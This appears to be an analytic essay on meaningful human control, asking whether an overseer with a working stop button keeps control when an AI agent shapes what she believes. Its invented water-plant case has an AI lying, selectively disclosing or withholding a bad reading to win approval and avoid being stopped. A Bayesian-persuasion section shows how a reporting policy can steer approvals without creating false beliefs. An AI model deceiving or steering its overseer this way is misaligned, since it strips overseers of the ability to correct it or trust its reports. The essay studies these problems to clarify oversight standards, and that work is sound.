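# Does human oversight still count as meaningful control when the AI has manipulated what the overseer believes?

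## Why a human with a stop button may not be in control

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that keeps humans in charge of what it does and answerable for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013, and writers on ethics and law have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI systems in general. Such systems usually have an overseer, a human who can approve, refuse or stop what the system does. Her decisions depend on what she knows, and much of that may come from the system she oversees.

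A stop button does not remove this dependence. A system can steer the overseer's decision by reporting one fact and leaving out another, even when the button works. She then acts on a manipulated belief, provisionally defined as a belief that someone else has shaped by bypassing her own assessment of the facts. It is unclear whether she still controls the system, whether her approval authorises what it does next, and who should answer for the result.

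### From weapons to other machines

People working on arms policy were already using the phrase "human control" before 2013. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces it to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and a 2010 statement by a group of experts on robot weapons. UNIDIR credits the British campaign group Article 36 with the longer phrase "meaningful human control", which appears in the group's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy.

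A minister had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. But according to the note, letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal requirements properly. Article 36 replied that the government's commitment to human control had to be more specific to rule this out. Even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in the weakest sense, because a human set the parameters of its mission.

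The group therefore called for meaningful control over each individual attack and set minimum requirements. The operator needs adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

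Under the doctrine note's looser test, the supervised attack would comply with the law if the human believed, on the information available, that it met the legal requirements. A supervisor misled by the aircraft's own reports would pass that test. Article 36's test is stricter because it also requires the information to be adequate.

In May 2014 states discussed meaningful human control at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UNIDIR reports that many welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. States have still not settled what it means. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* observes that they agree only that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. By 2025 the negotiators were working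 on a text with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that they argued over its meaning. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

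The idea of meaningful human control also spread beyond the military. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered what they regard as its first full philosophical account, which they meant to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. It has two conditions: tracking, which concerns the reasons and facts a system responds to, and tracing, which concerns the humans to whom its behaviour can be traced back. One of their examples is a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a white truck for part of the sky, and the driver died. Writers on medicine have since asked the same questions about surgical robots. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps and may ask a human for permission along the way. They raise the problem more clearly, because an agent can send the request for permission and the grounds for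 granting it in the same message.

### What presence in the loop leaves out

Engineers call a human "in the loop" when a system cannot act without her, and "on the loop" when it acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. She can meet either definition without understanding what the system is doing.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagine a person whose job is to press a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, and no weapon fires without her, but she does not know what she is shooting at or why. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British politicians that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016)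 treat this point as one of two premises behind the requirement for meaningful human control. The other is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.

The person in the light-bulb room lacks information and acts by reflex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe other ways of being present without being in control. A human may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. She may have too few options, as when the only alternative to a bad plan is to shut everything down. She may even deliberately affect the outcome and still lack control, because she cannot respond properly under the circumstances or is in no position to understand what the system can really do. This last case comes closest to deception, since she acts on purpose and her controls work, but she misunderstands the situation. For Santoni de Sio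 and van den Hoven, that misunderstanding is enough to undermine her control, whether or not anyone caused it.

Cases like these led the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to propose a very demanding standard in 2014, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and may decide within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot still has control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. They ask only for enough information about the target,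 the weapon and the context to make that judgment.

This objection seems right. The manipulated overseer cannot lose control merely because a machine supplies her facts or because some facts are missing. If she did, the pilot would have no control either, and neither would a doctor who reads a scan. But the pilot's radar differs from some AI agents. It may break down, and the pilot may learn how often it does, but its errors do not depend on whether they would lead the pilot to fire. An AI agent seeking approval can select what it shows the overseer according to whether she will then approve.

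Roff and Moyes make accurate information a condition of control. They say the user should understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate. They add that a user's confidence in information depends on factors such as how reliable its source has been and whether the user can verify it, and that other systems may manage this confidence for the user. If the AI being overseen is one of those systems, the overseer relies on it for the means of checking it.

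### Stopping, controlling, authorising and answering

The phrase "a human can always stop it" tends to conflate four things, including the power to stop a system and control over it. The power to stop a system depends on switches, access and time, while control depends on how the human uses such powers and what she understands when she does. The weapons cases show that a person can have either one without the other. A commander who launches a missile that nobody can recall may still control its use, provided that he knows how it behaves and where he is sending it. If the light-bulb room had an off switch, the person there could stop the weapon, but she would have learned nothing about when to do so.

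A valid approval authorises an act, which means it makes the act permissible, or makes it the approver's own, when it otherwise would not be. Authorising something is different from controlling it. A patient who consents to an operation authorises it, although the surgeon controls the knife, and a hacker who seizes a power station controls it without authorising anything. Checking that the approver pressed the right key therefore cannot establish that an approval is valid.

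Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and bear its consequences. Roff and Moyes describe it as a process that follows the event but also shapes conduct beforehand, because people who expect to face consequences have a reason to meet the standard. People who had little control can still be held accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company might therefore owe compensation for an accident even if no court could fairly convict any of its staff over it.

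A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe a weapon that humans built and deployed, but that fails and strikes a target no human chose. Their real example is from the 2003 Iraq war, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. A government or company could nominally close such a gap by naming someone in advance as the responsible human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the matching control may be unfair and also hard to enforce in court. An overseer with a stop button is an obvious person to name, because her approval is logged. People disagree about who else might be responsible in her place and whether every such gap is real.

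### The officer at the water plant

In an invented case, an AI agent runs a town's water-treatment plant. One evening it asks the duty officer to approve skipping one filter stage overnight. She can approve the change or stop the agent, which would also stop the plant. One test reading suggests that the water will be safe without that stage, and another suggests that it will not. The officer approves without ever learning of the bad result.

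The stop button works throughout. She knows where it is, she has the time to press it, and nobody threatens her. Whether the bad reading was accurate is a separate matter. If it was, the town drinks poorly filtered water in the morning; if the sensor was faulty, the water may have been fine all along. In either case she decided without a fact that she would have wanted to weigh. There are five ways in which this could have come about. (To say that the agent "expects" or "wants" something is shorthand for what it predicts and what its behaviour serves to bring about, and the case assumes nothing about whether it has a mind.)

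When the agent lies, both results appear on her screen, but the agent reports the bad reading as good, so she believes something false.

In the selective report, the agent shows the officer only the good reading. It leaves out the bad one to keep itself running, because an officer who saw both might well press stop. This is selective disclosure, which means telling only true things, chosen so that the listener reaches the conclusion the speaker wants.

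In the protective omission, the officer sees the same single reading on her screen. The agent judges the bad reading to be very probably a sensor fault and expects she would stop the plant needlessly if she saw it. It hides the reading to spare her and the town that mistake. Its estimate may be good, perhaps better than hers would have been.

In the case where the gap is honest, a connection failed somewhere between the sensor and the software, so the bad reading never reached the agent. The agent passed on all the data it had.

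Under the agreed filter, the agent has the bad reading but leaves it out because the officer herself had earlier told it to drop readings of that kind, perhaps after too many false alarms.

Apart from the lie, the variants give the officer the same evidence (one good reading and one request) and the same two buttons. An observer who looked only at her screen and her hands could not tell the variants apart. So if she has more control in one than in another, the difference must lie somewhere else, such as in the agent's purpose or in what she decided weeks before.

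In the lie, the stop button works, but the report she relies on to decide whether to press it is false. How much control does the button still give her? In the selective report, every statement is true, but the choice of statements leads her to the same mistake. Does the truth of each statement make any moral difference? In the protective omission, the AI has a good aim and its estimate is probably correct. Do these give the decision back to her, or only make its loss less harmful? In the honest gap, she is just as ignorant, though nobody has steered her. Does control fail because the overseer lacks a fact, or only when someone has arranged for her to lack it? In the agreed filter, she arranged it herself. Did she use her control or surrender it by setting that rule, and does the rule cover a reading she would have wanted to see tonight?

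## When selective disclosure becomes manipulation

The selective report contains no false statement. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, partly because they disagree about what manipulation is. They agree more about what lying is, and we can use its definition to distinguish some of the five variants.

### Lies, misleading truths and silence

On the traditional definition, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), by James Mahon, notes that the statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. By the same definition, someone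 who sincerely reports a falsehood has not lied.

The first of the five variants, the lie, fits this definition if we grant that the agent has something like belief and intention. Even if the sensor was faulty and the water was fine, the agent still lied, because its false statement was about what the test showed.

A true statement can mislead just as well as a false one. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. The selective report works in much the same way. Including one good reading with a request to skip a filter stage suggests that the test results support the request, and the officer concludes that no test came back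 bad. Her conclusion is false even if the bad reading was a sensor fault.

Silence is harder to classify. Mahon holds that there are no lies of omission on the traditional definition, because someone who says nothing makes no statement, but he makes an exception for silence that both sides have agreed to treat as a signal. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Machines often report by agreed silence, as when the absence of an alarm means there is no fault. If the plant's manual had said that the agent would flag every bad reading, the agent's silence about this one would have amounted to a false statement, and the selective report would have been a lie.

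Some writers count any withholding with intent to deceive as lying, which makes lying and deceiving the same thing. Joseph Ellin distinguishes them. In the passages that *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces, he defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. He says deception includes misleading true statements and deliberately withholding information in a way that leads someone to a false conclusion. Both descriptions fit the selective report. They also fit the protective omission, since a kind purpose does not change what the agent did to the officer's beliefs. The abstract of Mahon's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) mentions a further dispute about whether deception must create a false belief or may consist in preventing a true one. This matters if the officer never thought about a second test, because the agent has then kept a truth from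 her without giving her any definite false belief about that test.

Every report leaves something out, so omission cannot be wrong in itself. A good summary omits what would not have changed the reader's decision. A poor one may omit the decisive reading by accident, leaving the officer as badly informed as the selective report does. But even a poor summariser is trying to include what is relevant, whereas the agent in the selective report includes what will win approval.

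Even if an agent cannot avoid selecting what to disclose, that does not entitle it to select in its own favour. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers a similar argument for "nudges", subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices. In its example, passengers on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

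In the honest gap, a broken connection causes the officer's mistake, and the agent neither lies nor selects what to report. Ellin says that deception can be inadvertent, so he might still describe the agent's incomplete report as deceptive. In the agreed filter, the officer has told the agent to leave out one kind of reading, so its silence means only that there was no bad reading of any other kind. If she has forgotten her instruction, she may draw a false conclusion, but the agent has not misled her. If the agent stretches a rule about minor alarms to cover a decisive reading, it is making the selection itself, and the case becomes a selective report or a protective omission.

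### Testing the main accounts of manipulation

Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure includes tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail. An agent that repeated its request every five minutes until the officer gave in would be using pressure, but the agent in the selective report asks only once.

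Many recent writers on technology define manipulation as hidden influence, which Noggle treats as one form of bypassing reason. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decision covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. The officer can see that the agent is asking for approval and offering a reading, but not that it chose this reading and left out another. That seems hidden enough to count as covert. According to the philosopher Alan Strudler, whom Noggle quotes, it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events has its desired effect only because the person is unaware of the chain. If the officer knew that the agent was holding back a bad result, the good one would probably not persuade her.

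The vulnerability the agent exploits is less obvious. The officer reasons well from the information she has, and the agent doesn't exploit any bias of hers, but she depends on it for the test results. If only flaws in reasoning counted as vulnerabilities, nobody could manipulate a careful reasoner by giving her selected facts, which is implausible. Dependence on an informant should therefore count too, and if it does, the selective report is manipulation. The usual objection to the hidden-influence account is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. This shows that some manipulation is open, but it gives no reason to think that hidden influence isn't manipulative.

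Taken literally, bypassing reason is a much narrower idea. It covers subliminal advertising and hypnosis as people imagine them to work, which is to produce behaviour without deliberation. The officer who receives the selective report does deliberate. She thinks about the reading and makes a sensible decision based on it. The agent relies on her doing so, since an officer who pressed buttons at random would be harder to steer. On a strict bypassing account, the agent therefore has not manipulated her.

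This is also a problem for the provisional definition of a manipulated belief, which refers to bypassing the believer's own assessment. The definition covers selective disclosure only if withholding a relevant fact from someone counts as bypassing her assessment. That is a reasonable reading, because an overseer who sees one test result when the agent has two hasn't assessed all the facts. But the definition then concerns the information she receives, and she may reason about that information perfectly well.

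Other philosophers drop the idea of bypassing and look at how the influence relates to the target's reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons but may leave the target's rationality intact. On Massimo Renzo's account, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons in order to make her respond to them badly. This closely fits the selective report.

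Noggle challenges such accounts because there are several kinds of reasons and it is unclear which ones matter. Suppose the sensor was faulty and the water was safe. The officer approved, and given all the facts, she had good reason to. But given the evidence the agent held, she had reason to weigh two conflicting tests, and the agent prevented her from doing so. Renzo can still call this manipulation, because he includes cases where someone does the right thing for the wrong reason. Even so, the evidence seems the better standard for an overseer, because she has to decide before anyone knows whether the water is safe.

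Trickery accounts also cover the selective report. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. So the agent may trick the officer by fixing her attention on one reading when she should be comparing two, even if she forms no false belief about a second test. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The selective report fits that description too, because one clean result is a much weaker reason than it looks when another test contradicts it.

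These theorists disagree over whether the induced state must actually be faulty or only one that the manipulator considers faulty. The protective omission shows why this might matter. The agent thinks it is leading the officer to a true belief, that the water is safe. But it also lets her believe that the tests found nothing wrong, which its own records contradict. It tricks her about the tests even if she is right about the water. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the influence typically goes against the target's self-interest. This fits customers and patients better than overseers, who decide on behalf of other people.

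Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition and is instead a cluster concept, with clear cases but no sharp boundary. Among the features he lists are a lack of transparency, effects that the target does not want, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. The selective report has all of these. It involves no pressure, but most pressure theorists say only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so the report could still be manipulative on their view. It is not manipulative under the literal bypassing account, but that account also excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, including guilt trips and exaggerated sales talk.

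### Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

The accounts above mostly assume a manipulator with a mind. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) discusses theories that define manipulation through the person who exerts the influence, and considers Noggle's the most significant. Noggle's manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes for the worse. If an AI agent has no intentions, it can neither manipulate anyone in this sense nor lie under the traditional definition, so even the first variant would be a false report rather than a lie.

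Even for humans, the intent requirement is open to doubt. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, even if one is unaware of having that aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts plausibly serve to make the relatives feel guilty, as they do, although Joan never consciously intends this. Small children also behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds.

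Noggle then considers an algorithm that tests variations of a website's interface and keeps those that produce more of some behaviour, such as purchases. The resulting interface may have features that would count as manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could say that manipulation requires no intention, or that it requires intention and the algorithm therefore does not manipulate. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors take a middle position, that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than humans do. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. One could also attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines AI systems that behave manipulatively when no human explicitly intends it, and sorts possible definitions of manipulation by their use of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

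Michael Klenk, in a 2022 work that Noggle cites, gives a definition that assumes less about the manipulator's mind. On his view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Suppose the developers had trained the plant's agent by rewarding it whenever an officer approved a change. Reports with a single clean reading won more approvals, so the agent learned to produce them. Nobody decided to hide anything, but nothing in the training checked whether the reports gave officers good reason to approve. Klenk's definition covers this case fairly well. Lack of concern for reasons cannot be sufficient for manipulation, though, since a broken cable has no such concern either. The influence must also have a purpose, and the nearest equivalent in a machine is the outcome that training or search has favoured.

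For the officer, this debate matters less than whether the missing reading would have reached her if it had been good. In the honest gap, the failed connection would have lost any reading, but the selective report would have included a good one. The selective reports she receives are therefore biased towards approval, and she can infer much less from the absence of bad news than she thinks. This is true whether the agent planned the omission, picked up a habit in training or has no mind at all. Faults can also produce this bias without any plan. If engineers repair the faults that cause needless shutdowns but overlook the ones that hide bad readings, the remaining faults will favour approval.

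Intent still makes some difference, both to who is to blame and to what happens when the officer looks more closely. If she asks for the raw data, a system with a fixed habit of dropping readings from its summaries may hand them over. But a system that predicts her reactions and pursues her approval may find another way to get that approval.

### When the officer knows how the agent reports

So far the officer has not known how the agent chooses what to tell her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the case where the listener does know. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both think 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows exactly how he designed it. By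 choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent, he gets her to convict 60% of the time.

The same structure applies to the water plant. Suppose that skipping the filter is safe on 30% of nights. The officer gains 1 if she approves a safe skip, loses 1 if she approves an unsafe one, and gets 0 if she stops the agent. With no report, approving would yield 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so she always stops the agent. With full disclosure, she approves only on the safe nights and gains an average of 0.3 a night.

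Now suppose the agent, which gains from every approval, chooses a coarse test and reports its result honestly. The test returns "fine" on every safe night and on 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 nights, it returns "fine" on all 30 safe nights and on 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, so when the officer reads "fine", the chance that the water is safe is 50%. Approving and stopping now have the same expected value for her. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, so she approves. She approves on 60% of nights, and her expected value is 0.

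The tie-breaking rule matters little. If the test returned "fine" on 2/5 of unsafe nights instead, she would strictly prefer to approve when she saw that result. She would approve on 58% of nights, with an expected payoff of 0.02.

The agent cannot win approval on more than 60% of nights, because the officer approves only if "fine" makes safety at least as likely as danger. The agent can therefore report "fine" on at most one unsafe night for each safe night. More generally, a rational listener's beliefs after the report must average out to what she believed before it. Here, the officer is 50% confident of safety on 60% of nights and certain of danger on the other 40%, which averages to her original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the listener's rationality places no other limit on the sender's choice of beliefs to induce.

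An officer who blindly trusts the word "fine" is much worse off. If the agent always says "fine", she approves every night and her expected payoff is −0.4.

| Reporting policy | Nights approved | Officer's expected result per night |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.3 |
| Coarse test, officer knows the policy | 60% | 0 |
| Always "fine", officer trusts it blindly | 100% | −0.4 |

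A system can steer a decision without producing a false belief. The trusting officer holds a false belief on 70 nights out of 100, but the officer who knows about the coarse test holds none. When she reads "fine", she correctly believes that the water has an even chance of being safe. Yet the agent gets twice as many approvals from her as it would with full disclosure, and half of them are for unsafe nights.

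In Kamenica's (2019) definition of "Bayesian persuasion", the listener understands how the information is generated. The selective report falls outside that model because the officer does not know the policy, and because Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the sender conceal a result once he has it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases between a known policy and blind trust. In its example, a central bank's report on the economy either follows the official procedure or, with some probability, contains whatever message a leader prefers, and the firm reading it cannot tell which.

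Suppose the agent at the plant has promised full disclosure, but on 10% of nights something replaces its report with "fine" regardless of the conditions. "Fine" then appears on 37 nights out of 100, of which 30 are safe, and an officer who knows these odds can expect an average payoff of 0.23 a night. If overrides happen on more than 3/7 of nights, she should always stop, even when the report says "fine". She therefore needs a fair idea of how often the agent departs from its policy, not certainty that it follows it. In the selective-report case, she wrongly believes that departures are rare or nonexistent.

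### Whether the agent manipulates an informed officer

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender as "manipulating her action for his own benefit", though economists use the word loosely. A better argument for calling it manipulation is that the agent designed the coarse test to win approvals, and that the test is worth nothing to the officer, whereas full disclosure was worth 0.3 a night to her. The scheme works because she can reason from evidence, which is close to what Renzo describes.

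Someone who sees through a scheme can still be manipulated by it, as an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow suggests. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The police officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the police officer's request. The malingerer seems to have manipulated both of them, the police officer through a false belief and the psychiatrist through her situation. The informed officer at the plant resembles the psychiatrist.

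There are also reasons not to call this manipulation. Nothing about the agent's influence is hidden from the overseer, and she isn't tricked, because she discounts "fine" by exactly the right amount. She is also no worse off than with no report, since she gets 0 either way. Mills would reserve "manipulation" for influence on the internal side of a choice, such as what a person believes, and would not extend it to changes in her circumstances. The judge in the original example is in a similar position, and many people would say that a prosecutor who picks tests to make conviction more likely is only doing his job.

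One side compares the officer's position with having no report and concludes that the agent has taken nothing from her, while the other compares it with full disclosure and concludes that she has lost the full value of the test results. The fair comparison depends on what the agent owes her. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is always wrong because it infringes some other right. That may be too sweeping as a general theory, but it fits this case well. A judge expects a prosecutor to argue for one side and can also hear the defence. The plant's agent, by contrast, is the system the officer is supposed to oversee, and she has a strong claim to the results it could give her. Full disclosure is therefore the right comparison here, and the agent has wrongfully steered her decision even though it has not manipulated her beliefs.

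Knowing the policy still lets her object to it, which the officer in the selective report cannot do. She could announce that she will stop the agent every night until it discloses everything. She would lose nothing by doing so, since approving on "fine" is worth no more to her than stopping. The threat would also work on an agent that wants approvals, because it would get 30 approvals in every 100 nights by disclosing everything and none by refusing. In practice she would rarely know the policy so exactly. *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, applies the model to persuasive AI and includes the objection that the model requires defining the set of possible states of the world, which is practically impossible in most cases. And if her employer has fixed the reporting policy and forbids her to stop the plant in protest, she can understand exactly how the agent steers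 her and still be unable to do anything about it.

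## What an overseer must know, according to treaties, laws and theories of oversight

The officer at the water plant has a claim to the test results because overseeing the agent is her job. Diplomats, legislators and writers on arms policy have all tried to say what someone in that job must know. Their exact wording matters because the selective report leaves her badly informed even though the information in it is accurate.

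### Accurate, sufficient or timely information

Horowitz and Scharre divide meaningful human control over weapons into three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, allow effective control. The word "conscious" rules out the person in the light-bulb room, who fires by reflex.

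The second component is harder to apply to a deceived operator, because the information must suffice "given what they know about the target, the weapon, and the context for action". If "what they know" covers whatever the operators believe, a misled operator can meet the standard. The officer has seen one clean test, which makes skipping the filter stage look safe. If the phrase means real knowledge, she doesn't meet it, since she doesn't know that the tests conflict. The second reading is better, because an operator who relies on a false belief cannot ensure that her action is lawful.

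Roff and Moyes list four elements of control: accurate information; predictable, reliable and transparent technology; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard. Accuracy alone is not enough in the officer's case, because it rules out the lie but not the selective report, in which every statement is accurate. The demand for transparent technology would have to rule out the selective report, and it does so only if transparency covers what the system leaves out.

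In *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019), the British defence researchers Boardman and Butcher define control as the ability to make informed choices early enough to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. An agent that chooses when to ask for approval also affects whether the overseer has enough time. If it asks the officer about a midnight change only five minutes beforehand, she has no time to send someone to the sensor.

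The United States uses a looser formula. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not define "appropriate". It deals with knowledge mainly through the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give them feedback on the system's status. It also requires tests against adaptive adversaries, which covers an enemy who fools the weapon, but it has no matching test for a weapon that misleads its own operator.

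"Sufficient" is the most useful of these words for the officer, because seeing only one of two conflicting readings is not enough. But she has the same single reading when the gap is honest, so her information is insufficient then too. A sufficiency standard therefore establishes that she is in no position to judge, but not whether the agent caused this. A rule against the agent causing it would have to govern how the system selects what it reports.

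### What the weapons negotiators kept and cut

The United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons wrote more detailed requirements and later removed some of them. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Those responsible for using such a weapon must be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. States should use realistic testing and training to make sure that the people involved understand what the weapon can and cannot do. They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed that last point and called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

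Most of this is general knowledge that a commander acquires before the mission. Such knowledge suits a weapon that acts alone after launch, because the commander has to predict what it will do. The plant officer, however, decides while the system is running, using a report about that night. She could know the agent's capabilities thoroughly and still not know about the second test.

A later draft, from July 2026, went further by requiring the operation of such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft and singled out the paragraph containing this requirement. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from early September, a lawyer for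 the organization urged states to keep these provisions.

The final report, which the group adopted by consensus on the night of 4 September, no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how humans exercise judgment. The word "meaningful" was already missing from the December draft. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

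For a deceived overseer, the loss of traceability probably matters most. The system that made the selection may also be the one that explains it, and a system that hides one test can also plausibly explain why the other was enough. A record that investigators can trace back to the sensor is harder to circumvent.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, made a smaller change. Presenting a revised draft on 3 September, he said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would require only that the matter "can be understood" (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). When he presented the adopted report a week later, he again described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). His reason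 is fair, since no government can guarantee what a soldier has grasped. But the weaker requirement would also be met when the system has kept the human in ignorance. The officer at the plant did not understand the risk, but somebody with access to the agent's data could have.

The rest of the December draft would not protect the officer either, if we apply it to the plant by analogy. It bars a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, but in the selective report the officer intervenes by approving the change. It requires that humans can deactivate the system in time, and she can. A responsible chain of command exists, and a human has assessed the proposal. The only provision she could invoke is the one on anticipating effects. She did not anticipate bad water, but the plant's owner would dispute whether she was "adequately" able to.

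After the review conference in November 2026, there is still no treaty rule on what the operator of an autonomous weapon must know. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Experts are now to work out an accord by 2028 and recommend whether it should bind states, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments.

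### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They identify four conditions. The person must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), know about the risk and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to carry out the action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

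They support each condition with cases in which only that condition is missing. A broken stop button gives its user only a "pseudo-option", so she lacks causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control because the work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have power, knowledge and self-control, but use them to overrule the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

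Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. An overseer typically needs to know what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are, how she can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. Sterz and colleagues say she needs enough knowledge to achieve her purpose, not perfect knowledge. They deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because an overseer needs to know different things about a factory robot and an admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

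The cases support the claim that each condition is necessary for reliable oversight. They are weaker evidence for the definition's other claim, that the four together are enough. A willing, attentive and well-informed officer may still draw the wrong conclusion from two conflicting tests. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because they think it mostly works through the other conditions. This is plausible if "knowledge" includes knowing how to weigh evidence, but epistemic access then becomes a demanding condition.

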